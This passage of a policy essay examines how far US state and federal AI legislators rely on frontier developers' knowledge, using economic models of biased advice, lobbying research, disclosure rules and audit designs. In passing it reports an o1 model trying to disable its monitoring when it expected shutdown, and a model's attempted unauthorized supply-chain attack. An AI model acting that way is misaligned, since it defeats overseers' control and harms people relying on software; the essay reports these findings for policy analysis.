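Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that companies did not invent the worry behind these laws. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people might be unable to stop a machine that pursued the wrong purpose. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines. He thought the first of these would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it remained under their control. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded decades later, in 2010, 2015 and 2021.

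Scientists outside the companies share this concern today. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, chaired an international scientific report on AI safety published in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. If people who gain nothing from the companies' success share the concern, it cannot be purely marketing.

This reply does not fully answer the criticism, because companies can decide how much attention an idea gets even when it is old and sincerely held. Wiener's warning had little effect on legislation for more than sixty years, and legislators took up the subject after ChatGPT had made the developers famous and their executives had begun to testify. Independent concern is also hard to separate entirely from company money, since Hinton spent a decade at Google and some donors have funded both safety research and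 developers. Narayanan and Kapoor are also independent scientists.

In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 other researchers wrote in *Science* that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems and to halt it if a model showed worrying capabilities. California's SB 53 contains neither power. Independent scientists and frontier developers broadly agreed about the danger, but the law was much closer to what the developers were already doing than to what those scientists wanted. If the companies' ideas influenced the legislature, they more likely affected its view of what a reasonable law looks like than its belief that the risk exists.

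## How far lawmakers depend on the companies' knowledge

Legislators may also have stayed close to existing company practice because they needed knowledge that developers had. That would justify some of the resemblance between company proposals and statutes, but not all of it, because knowing how a model works is not enough to decide how strict a law should be.

In April 2026, days after OpenAI's chief executive published a blueprint for regulating AI, Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, a feature on the news site Semafor, collected three opinions on how much influence the industry should have over the rules:

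- Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wanted the government to collect as much information from companies as it can. But he thought AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author."
- Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought governments were so far behind that they often did not know what to ask. Rules that ignored what companies knew might fail or do harm. He also thought that campaign money and the revolving door had damaged the trust that cooperation requires.
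- Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with the industry-backed political fund Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. He accepted that academics, officials and voters should take part too.

### The argument for reliance

Put together, the case that Chilukuri and Leamer make has four premises:

1. Legislators who don't understand frontier models will write bad rules.
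2. The companies have the necessary knowledge and the government lacks it.
3. The government cannot get it elsewhere, or build it up, in time.
4. Companies will share it usefully only if they help to shape the rules.

Developers once used most of their computing power for training, but they now also use a lot of it when a model works through a problem for a user. A legislator who did not know this might set a threshold based on training compute alone and miss some of the most capable systems.

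Hauser seems to accept this premise and much of the second, since he wants the government to collect companies' information. Chilukuri wants to narrow the gap in expertise, so for him the third premise describes a temporary problem. Leamer mostly argues against excluding the industry, which Hauser did not propose. They disagree mainly about the fourth premise, which concerns whether a legislature can get the knowledge without giving up some control of the law.

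The answer depends on what people mean by "expertise". Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would need three different things:

| What the legislature needs | Example | Do only companies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts | What the model did in the developer's unpublished tests | Mostly, until someone compels or leaks the information |
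| Technical skill | How to design such a test and tell whether the result means anything | No, but few outsiders have it, and using it is expensive |
| A judgment of acceptable risk | How much help to a weapon-builder is too much | No |

### Facts that only developers hold

The companies' advantage over lawmakers is greatest on facts they keep private. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened an expert group, which wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for efforts to reduce risk, and 15 percent for the effects of models once people were using them.

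A company may know facts that lawmakers do not, but that does not entitle it to write the law. After a car crash, the driver may be the only person who knows how fast he was going, and the police can use his account without asking him to set the speed limit. Legislatures can also compel testimony and documents, though they rarely do so before drafting a bill.

Some companies have misled the public about what their own research showed. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, in 1954, tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while their own research confirmed the harm. When Congress required a warning on cigarette packs in the 1960s, the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to a single mild line. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The experts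 in both industries were competent, but regulators who relied on what the companies chose to tell them would still have reached the wrong conclusions.

Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI developers have the same motives, and they note that many developers have published safety policies. But the examples show that the government has more reason to require disclosure when only the companies know the facts.

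Developers also lack some important facts. A company that publishes an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it, so the firms that host copies for download may know more about its use. Outsiders can find dangers that a developer's own tests missed, because there are many more of them trying different things. University researchers, for example, showed that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on other companies' models.

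### Technical skill in government

Britain has done the most to build technical skill inside government. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million (about $88 million) a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before release. An older version of the institute's website listed just over 30 technical staff, so the team has roughly tripled within about three years. Some of its senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

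Besides checking what companies tell it, the institute published its own view of best practice for frontier developers in October 2026. Later that month it released an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). California's SB 53 largely accepts the industry's account of good practice, but a legislature advised by such a body would not need to.

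But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has expertise independent of the companies, but it needs their cooperation to access unreleased models. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so legislators elsewhere cannot learn from that work.

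Even skilled evaluators need money to run thorough tests. The institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a system with $100 of computing might succeed with $10,000. A government that can afford only the first test would have to rely on the developer for the results of the second.

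The British institute's budget is small for a government and even smaller for a leading developer. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture for outside evaluation is worth about $200 million a year, more than twice that budget. In a 2026 job advertisement, the institute described itself as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI. If so, no other government has as much expertise to draw on.

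The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created in 2025 by renaming the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, about a ninth of what the British body now gets each year. CAISI has agreements with developers to test models and, like its British counterpart, works with American developers on a voluntary basis. In September 2025 it published its own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

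Members of Congress can at least call on CAISI, but state legislatures have no comparable body. California places scientists in legislative offices for a year through a fellowship program and can ask its universities for help, but it has no staff who test frontier models.

### Skill outside government and the companies

Nonprofit evaluators have much of the skill that governments lack. METR, for example, tests how long and complex a task a model can complete by itself. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to study a model before release, and may agree to restrictions on what it publishes. It also has a reason not to annoy the developer, because it will ask for access again.

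University researchers can study released models more freely, though often at some legal risk. Companies' terms of service can forbid the experiments that reveal a model's flaws, and a researcher who runs them could lose her account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. Universities also depend on companies for computing power, which is one reason SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The legislature would have to fund the cluster.

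In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 outside research projects on making AI systems behave as people intend.

The third premise is false as a general claim, because Britain built a capable team in about three years. It was closer to the truth for an American state legislature that wanted to act in 2025, though even there legislators could consult universities and nonprofits instead of the companies, as California's did.

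### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Technical skill cannot settle how much risk the public should accept, and a developer is in a poor position to decide it. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and be worth another $1 billion to its customers, but carry a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the public $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion in benefits, so the public would be better off without the release.

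If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, against a gain of $2 billion. A developer that reported every fact truthfully and designed excellent tests would still have a financial reason to release the model.

Companies also disagree with one another, so technical knowledge alone does not settle the question. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, set a far higher threshold for severe harm than Anthropic's draft bill did. The public is divided too. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 31 percent were worried about generative AI, 27 percent optimistic, 17 percent pessimistic, and 11 percent excited.

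The three kinds of expertise overlap. Choosing which dangers to test for involves judging which dangers matter. Companies also know what a safeguard would cost them and what customers would lose, and legislators should consider both when deciding how strict to be.

SB 53 lets each large developer set its own danger thresholds, although this is the judgment on which the company has the weakest claim to expertise. Defenders of the law can say that the legislature had no agreed thresholds to adopt in 2025. That is a reason to leave the question open for a while, for developers as much as for everyone else.

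### How California got its advice

Newsom's expert group is the best available test of whether a state can get advice without relying on companies. He asked for its help in September 2024. The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on June 17, three weeks before Anthropic released its transparency proposal. Its members came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. More than 60 outsiders commented on the draft, and academics, companies and civil society groups each contributed at least a quarter of the responses.

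According to USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, the group's recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers "clearly informed" the drafting of SB 53. The statute did not follow all of the group's advice, however:

| What the expert group favored | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices and the results of tests | Required it |
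| Protection for whistleblowers | Included it |
| Reports of harmful incidents from developers and the public | Required developers to report and let the public do so |
| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | Developers need only disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| More openness about training data and how people use models | Left it out, though a separate California law of 2024 covers training data |
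| Not relying on computing power alone to decide whom the law covers | Added a revenue threshold, but only for the heavier duties |

The legislature adopted the recommendations that the largest developers could most easily accept and left out some that would have exposed them to closer scrutiny. Company influence could explain this, but so could doubts about whether there were enough competent evaluators, which several commenters on the draft had raised. The revenue threshold is similarly ambiguous. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on a company's size, because a small firm can build a risky model, but they also thought size could be a sensible test if the aim was to protect start-ups.

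The group had some ties to the industry. Its report listed members by university, but several also had companies. Fei-Fei Li had World Labs. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had co-founded the AI company Together AI, and Ion Stoica, an outside reviewer, had co-founded the data company Databricks. None of the three companies was among the largest frontier developers.

The group also needed information from the developers, and some of its most striking evidence came from documents they had published voluntarily. For example, it cited OpenAI's report that its o1 model, when it believed it was about to be shut down, tried to disable the system monitoring it in 5 percent of tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, devised the test but could run it before release only because OpenAI gave it access. California showed that a legislature can find technical skill outside the companies in nine months,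 but it still depended on what the companies chose to reveal.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Advice from companies also saves legislators work, which may matter more than whether it changes their minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) uses this idea to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Lobbyists trying to buy votes or persuade doubters would have little reason to do this, but it makes sense if they are helping their allies get more done.

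In this theory, a legislator has a limited supply of staff time and cares about several issues. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI and 80 on everything else. A company could help in two ways:

- It could hand over a finished analysis that saves the office 10 hours. The senator now has the equivalent of 110 hours. If she divides them as before, AI gets 22 hours and everything else gets 88, so most of the gift goes to issues the company does not care about.
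- It could offer an hour of its own experts' time for every hour the office spends on AI. The same 20 hours now do the work of 40. Since AI work has become so productive, the senator might raise her own share to 30 hours, which would do the work of 60, and cut everything else to 70.

Hall and Deardorff think lobbying works more like the second arrangement, which they compare to a matching grant. A lobbyist needs the legislator's office to take part, because only a legislator can introduce a bill or negotiate with colleagues. The senator's opinions have not changed, but she now does more about AI and less about, say, housing.

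The theory also explains why groups with little money get meetings, since legislators can use good research from a nonprofit as readily as research from a company. By contrast, the evidence that campaign contributions buy votes is mixed. Hall and Deardorff cite a study in which farm groups that appeared to buy votes paid only about $180 more per legislator during the debate on a 1985 farm bill. But they ran no test of their own and mainly showed that their model fitted patterns others had already found.

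SB 53 fits the theory quite well. Senator Wiener wanted a frontier AI law before Anthropic supported one, and the nonprofit Encode helped sponsor his bill. Help from either organization would have made it easier for him to pursue a law he already wanted, rather than persuading him to want one.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig raised a serious objection to this benign picture. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias's summary of it. Interest groups with money can offer legislators much more help than others can, so legislators drift toward the parts of their agenda that those groups support. Suppose a legislator favors both a disclosure law and a ban on dangerous releases. If companies supply language, witnesses and cost estimates for the disclosure law and nothing for the ban, she will probably finish the disclosure law first. The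 companies will have affected which law the public gets, even though she sincerely supports both.

### When legislators copy business's bills

The best evidence about which legislators rely on prewritten bills concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). Companies and mostly conservative state legislators write model bills together in its committees, and the legislators then introduce them in their own states. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a text analysis by the political scientist Molly Jackman found that legislators introduced some of these bills word for word.

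*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) uses an internal ALEC list of the 231 bills that states enacted from the group's model bills in 1995. It compares the number enacted in each of 49 states with a survey of legislators, and finds that states passed more ALEC bills if their legislators were conservative and had little time or staff for policy work. The paper's statistical model predicts about 14 enactments where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two where they spent the most.

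He found the same pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Legislators who led no committee, and so had less staff, took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts. The gap was much wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent against 10 percent. Having less staff made no detectable difference among the most liberal.

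An Oregon representative said ALEC's help was appealing because his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session.

These are correlations from a single year, and Hertel-Fernandez had no similar group on the left to compare with ALEC. The correlations suggest that companies' drafts have the most influence where legislators are short of help and already sympathetic to business. That sympathy probably matters less in frontier AI, where Anthropic's proposals have appealed mainly to legislators who want regulation.

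California and New York enacted few ALEC bills in 1995, and both have well-staffed legislatures. But general staff can't supply specialized knowledge of frontier models, so a legislature that writes its own tax law may still need help with AI. The risk of copying is probably greater in states that have yet to act and have part-time legislators, such as Utah, whose legislature meets for 45 days a year. Utah's failed HB 286 borrowed California's revenue threshold, which suggests that other states may copy California's statute more often than a company's draft. If so, whatever companies gained or lost in California could spread to states where they never lobbied.

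### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Economists have studied how much a legislator can learn from an adviser who wants something different. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In it, the adviser can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

Suppose the risk from frontier models is a number, r, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer knows r and the legislature does not. The public and the legislature want the law's strictness to equal r, while the developer wants it to equal r − 0.1, which is always slightly weaker. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the law's strictness and that side's ideal.

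The developer cannot credibly report the exact risk. If legislators believed its reports, a developer facing a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the law it wanted. If legislators responded by adding 0.1 to every report, it would report 0.4, and legislators would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and call the dividing line t. When legislators hear "low", they know that the risk is somewhere between 0 and t, so they choose the average, t/2. When they hear "high", they choose (1 + t)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would move the line. Its ideal, t − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two laws:

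t − 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2

This gives t = 0.7, so the law's strictness is 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer facing a risk of 0.75 wants a law of 0.65. It truthfully says "high", because 0.85 is closer to 0.65 than 0.35 is.

No finer set of messages works with a bias of this size. For a bias of b, the line is at 0.5 + 2b, so at a bias of 0.25 it reaches 1 and the developer would call every risk "low". Legislators would then learn nothing and would have to choose 0.5 whatever the developer told them.

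The developer's bias mostly makes the law less precise. The average law is still 0.5, the same as the average risk, because legislators allow for the developer's motives. But if the risk is 0.69, they hear "low" and pass a law about half as strict as the public needs. Legislators who did not allow for the bias would always pass laws that were 0.1 too weak.

The model also contains the strongest formal argument for letting companies write the law. The public's average loss is:

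- 0.083 if legislators ignore the developer and choose 0.5;
- 0.031 if they ask its advice and hear "low" or "high";
- 0.01 if they let the developer write the law, since it would use everything it knows and miss the public's ideal by 0.1 each time.

The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that when an expert's bias is small, letting the expert decide is often better than asking for advice. In this example, letting the developer decide is better than guessing without its input only if the bias is below about 0.29.

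Nobody has measured the bias of an AI company, and it may well be larger than 0.1. In the earlier example, the developer wanted to release a model whose expected harm was well above its total benefit. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the risk exactly, but developers are often unsure how dangerous their models are. The calculation therefore supports some reliance on companies only where their interests are close to the public's, as they may be on the wording of a technical definition. Their interests are much further apart on penalties or the power to stop a release.

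### Claims that legislators can check

The results are very different if legislators can check what the developer tells them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modeled this case in 1986, assuming that an interested party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

Suppose the legislature announces that it will treat silence as a sign of the highest possible risk and pass a law with a strictness of 1. A developer facing a risk of 0.6 would rather prove it and get a law with a strictness of 0.6. Every developer whose risk is below the maximum has the same reason to disclose, so the legislature learns the true risk even if the developer's bias is 0.25 or more.

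Legislators can get a developer to reveal what it knows by assuming the worst if it stays silent. This works only if they know which way the developer leans, the developer can prove its claims, and they know it has the facts. The last condition is the least likely to hold in AI, because a company may not have run the test, so legislators cannot fairly assume the worst about a silent one. Suppose developers want the loosest law available, risk is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and legislators think there is an even chance that a given developer has tested its model. They would then respond to silence with a law suited to a risk of about 0.59. Developers whose tests showed a lower risk would publish the results. Those with worse results would stay silent, and legislators could not tell them from companies that never tested.

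Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition between informants can protect legislators who are too unsophisticated to be suspicious. If two parties want opposite things and both know the facts, each will reveal what the other would like to hide. Court cases rely partly on opposing parties doing this.

Lawmakers have few sources who are both well informed and at odds with the companies. Safety groups usually want stricter laws than companies do, but they lack the companies' private information. Rival developers are better able to find problems in one another's models, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. But neither could see the other's unreleased models, and both benefit if the law is light on all developers. Legislators will probably learn most from the companies when those companies disagree, as they did over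 SB 1047.

Hall and Deardorff doubted that models like Crawford and Sobel's describe most lobbying, because legislators have many other sources and lobbyists mainly talk to people who agree with them. They also noted that a lobbyist who lies may never get another meeting, which makes claims more reliable than in that model. These points apply mostly to claims that someone will eventually check. If a company estimates that an audit would delay a release by three months, and the legislature drops the audit as a result, no one may ever check whether the estimate was right.

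### Whether disclosure laws reduce later dependence

Disclosure laws shaped by the companies could still make later laws less dependent on them, which is the best reply to people who distrust such laws. Developers would have to publish facts that they now share only when it suits them. Legislators could then write stricter rules without relying on companies to volunteer information. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this kind of "evidence-generating" policy.

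A disclosure law such as SB 53, which punishes false statements, also makes a developer's claims more like the ones in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Honest companies could benefit too. In the Crawford and Sobel example, the developer's average loss falls from 0.041 when it can say only "low" or "high" to 0.01 when it can prove the exact risk, because legislators no longer have to guess. A developer might therefore support a law against lying for a reason other than burdening rivals.

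Whether SB 53 works this way depends on which facts it brings out and who sees them:

| Fact | What SB 53 requires | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety policy | Publication | They can read it, but not easily tell whether the company follows it |
| Results of tests before release | Publication, though the developer chooses the tests | Partly, by testing the released model |
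| Critical safety incidents | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No; the public will get an anonymized summary |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | A summary for the same office | No |
| How the developer trained the model | Nothing | No |

Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone with a weapon could help others do the same. But it means that, outside the company, only a few state officials know about many of the most important events.

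Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in a paper on SB 53 that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies report. The group wrote the paper to stop Congress from adopting SB 53 as the national standard, so the paper emphasizes the law's weaknesses, but its description of the law is fair on this point.

Disclosure requirements could even reduce what companies know. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that a firm has less reason to run a test if it must publish every result, because it can no longer keep bad results to itself. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess risk but does not prescribe any particular assessment, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could leave the test out of its policy. Requiring certain tests would remove that option, but choosing them would take technical skill.

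The same problem arises when the reports reach the state, because someone there must be able to judge whether the tests were any good. Bommasani and colleagues also note that even mandatory reporting systems have missing reports. If only people who work for developers can interpret a disclosure, the legislature will rely on developers for expertise instead of facts. The public might then be no better informed, although it would be easier to catch a company that contradicted itself.

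Legislators do not need much skill to get some benefits from disclosure rules. They can see that one company's threshold is far looser than another's and ask why, which they could not do reliably when companies were free to publish nothing.

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether disclosure will make lawmakers less dependent on the companies' knowledge. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized incident summaries in January 2027, and the state's technology department will make yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. If legislators use those documents to propose duties that the companies did not suggest, the argument for starting with disclosure will look much stronger. If the next amendments again follow what developers were already doing, it will be hard to argue that the first law made the legislature more independent.

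## Ways to use company knowledge while keeping the decision public

Disclosure may eventually make legislators less dependent on developers, but lawmakers have to write and enforce rules before then. They can use what companies know while limiting what the companies gain by supplying it, mainly by controlling who drafts a law, who else sees the companies' information, and who checks compliance. Economists have tested one of these safeguards, changing who assigns and pays auditors, in a large field experiment. The evidence for the others comes mostly from theory and case studies.

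### Who writes the first draft

Whoever writes the first version of a bill has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes to it. Governments and companies have started frontier AI rules in four ways:

| Procedure | Example | Who could comment early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company circulates a draft | Anthropic's federal bill, 2026 | The few congressional offices that received it | Critics see the text late or never |
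| Legislators publish a discussion draft | The Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Anyone | Long texts favor groups with paid staff |
| A commission of experts advises | California's expert group, 2024–25 | Anyone, on a draft report | The commission does not write the statute |
| Independent chairs draft with many participants | The European Union's code of practice, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 registered participants | Companies may get separate meetings |

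A company draft shows lawmakers what a policy would look like as law. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in that form. The blogger thezvi objected that a circulated bill also makes the company's position the starting point for later compromises. Anthropic promised changes in response to criticism that began only after someone leaked the text. A company can also draft the easy parts and leave out the difficult ones. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint left policymakers to define the thresholds and build the institutions that would assess models.

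A public discussion draft lets critics read a bill before its sponsors commit to the text. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft and opened an inbox for comments. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* reports that reading it took about a week, with help from an AI model. Companies can pay lawyers to do this reading, and law firms publish summaries for clients. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) appeared within days. A public draft therefore prevents secrecy but does little about the information overload that Wagner described.

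A commission can get technical advice from people outside the largest developers, as California's did. But bargaining over a bill's wording happens later, in the legislature, where the commission has no vote. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it cited the recommendations of California's commission, which it described as a group of "academics and industry experts". A company can use a commission's authority to support the parts of its advice that the company likes.

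### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It adds heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The act states these duties broadly, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that it complies in some other way.

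The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined four working groups and commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Companies could argue for any change, but only the chairs could edit the text. The chairs published the final version in July 2025.

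The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that provide the models, because those companies would have to carry out the code and knew what it would cost. But in April 2025 two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave the companies privileged access and that civil society groups mostly had to submit written questions in large online meetings.

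The third draft made it optional for companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The change fits the complaint, but nobody has shown that the workshops caused it. The final code also contains requirements the companies had reason to dislike. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. SB 53 does not require independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

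Independent chairs address agenda-setting because companies do not choose the starting text, but they are a weaker defense against information capture if one side meets them in private. The Commission could have published minutes of the provider workshops and any documents the companies supplied, then let other participants reply before the next draft. Because signing is voluntary, chairs who want companies to sign also have a reason to give way, and publishing minutes would not remove that incentive.

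### Giving public-interest groups the regulator's access

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms than by prosecuting every violation. But cooperation requires regulators to have discretion and a long relationship with firms, and capture develops under the same conditions.

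Their solution, which they called tripartism, gives a public-interest group three powers:

1. It sees all the information the regulator sees.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the statute as the regulator can.

A firm would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted the group's position to be contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too friendly with the industry.

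Since 1970, American law has let a workers' representative accompany government workplace safety inspectors. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionized workplaces had more and longer inspections and higher penalties than others. This suggests that an informed third party makes enforcement stricter, although unionized workplaces may differ in other ways and Weil did not measure capture.

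No frontier AI law gives a nonprofit these powers. H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill, would give a version of them to state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and verifiers' assessments and could also sue. A developer that had won over the Commerce Department would still face those officials. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have to stop until the federal case ended. An administration friendly to the developer could file a weak lawsuit and settle it. The state cases would revive only if a court dismissed the federal one without ruling on the merits.

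Giving nonprofits access to company information would raise the risk of leaks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A legislature could limit access to a few vetted staff at each group. It would also have to decide which groups represent the public, since an association of start-ups and a safety group such as Encode would both claim to. Once included, a group might avoid making trouble for fear of losing its seat.

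### Making companies plan

*Management-Based Regulation*, a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, describes another way to use company knowledge. A regulator can require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it, instead of telling firms which technology to use or what results to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer thought such rules suited industries in which firms differ a lot and regulators cannot easily measure results. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, and SB 53's framework requirement is a rule of this kind.

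Planning rules reduce one opportunity for capture, because the legislature does not need companies to tell it which safeguards to write into the statute. But they create another at the enforcement stage, because a firm may write a plan that commits it to little. The environmental economist Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce pollution. Factories there cut toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere, but the difference lasted only about six years.

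Meat inspection shows what happens when a regulator can enforce companies' plans but not their results. In 1996 the Agriculture Department began requiring each plant to write a plan identifying the points where meat could become contaminated, and to monitor those points. It also tested the meat for salmonella and treated repeated failures as grounds for closing a plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not close a plant for failing those tests, partly because the bacteria might have arrived with the raw meat. After the ruling, a plant still had to follow its plan, but it could stay open even if it failed the tests.

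H.R. 9925 tries to prevent weak plans by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Regular review might also prevent the decline that Bennear found. The department would still need staff who could tell a demanding requirement from an easy one.

### Expertise built together in electricity security

In *Beyond Regulatory Capture* (2018), a study of cybersecurity for the American electricity grid, Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg questioned the assumption that an industry starts out with the expertise that regulators lack. Utilities understood their equipment and security specialists understood attacks, but few people knew how to protect a grid from hackers or audit a utility's defenses. In Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's account, utilities, regulators and auditors developed that knowledge together as they wrote and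 enforced the rules.

Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in 2005, two years after a major blackout. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order the body to address a problem, but it cannot write one itself.

The first cybersecurity standards, approved in 2008, let each utility decide which of its facilities were critical and therefore covered. The next year the drafting body's chief security officer reported that only 31 percent of the organizations that answered a survey had identified any critical facilities. By 2013 the commission had approved standards with fixed criteria, such as a 1,500-megawatt threshold for power plants.

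SB 53 also lets companies make the most important judgment by setting their own danger thresholds. The grid case suggests that legislators can start this way and tighten the rules later, if a public body has the authority to reject the companies' work and learns enough to use it. But the correction took about five years, which is a long time in AI. Close cooperation can also lead officials to adopt the industry's assumptions, as Kwak feared. The grid is also only one case, and the industry's customers and insurers wanted reliable power too.

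### Audits and licensed verifiers

An audit uses a company's knowledge without letting the company make the final judgment about what it means. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit) or whether the framework is good enough (an adequacy assessment). A developer with a very weak framework could pass the first and fail the second.

Of the three state laws, only Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the federal proposals build on that requirement. California legislators have instead considered rewarding developers that use outside evaluators. As introduced in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That approach encourages companies to cooperate,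 but also to look for the easiest certifier.

A proposal before the Massachusetts state senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a September 2026 report by The Information. Anthropic's support counts against the claim that it always prefers the lightest rule. But the federal draft it was circulating would have overridden state rules on third-party audits, probably including this one. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of H.R. 9925, according to Amuse on X. That bill also requires verification, but it would replace state requirements with a single national one.

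H.R. 9925 uses both kinds of check: compliance audits for large developers, and adequacy assessments by licensed verification organizations for the very large ones. Developers would publish redacted audit reports, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The bill also deals with several ways in which a developer might control its verification organization:

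- **Licensing.** The Commerce Department would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. Applicants would also have to report their sources of funding.
- **Reporting.** The organization would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a finding after reading it.
- **Access.** The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff. The report would have to mention any material limit on what the organization saw.
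- **Rechecks.** The department could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding.
- **Loss of license.** If a model that an organization had verified turned out not to be safe enough, the organization would lose its license unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

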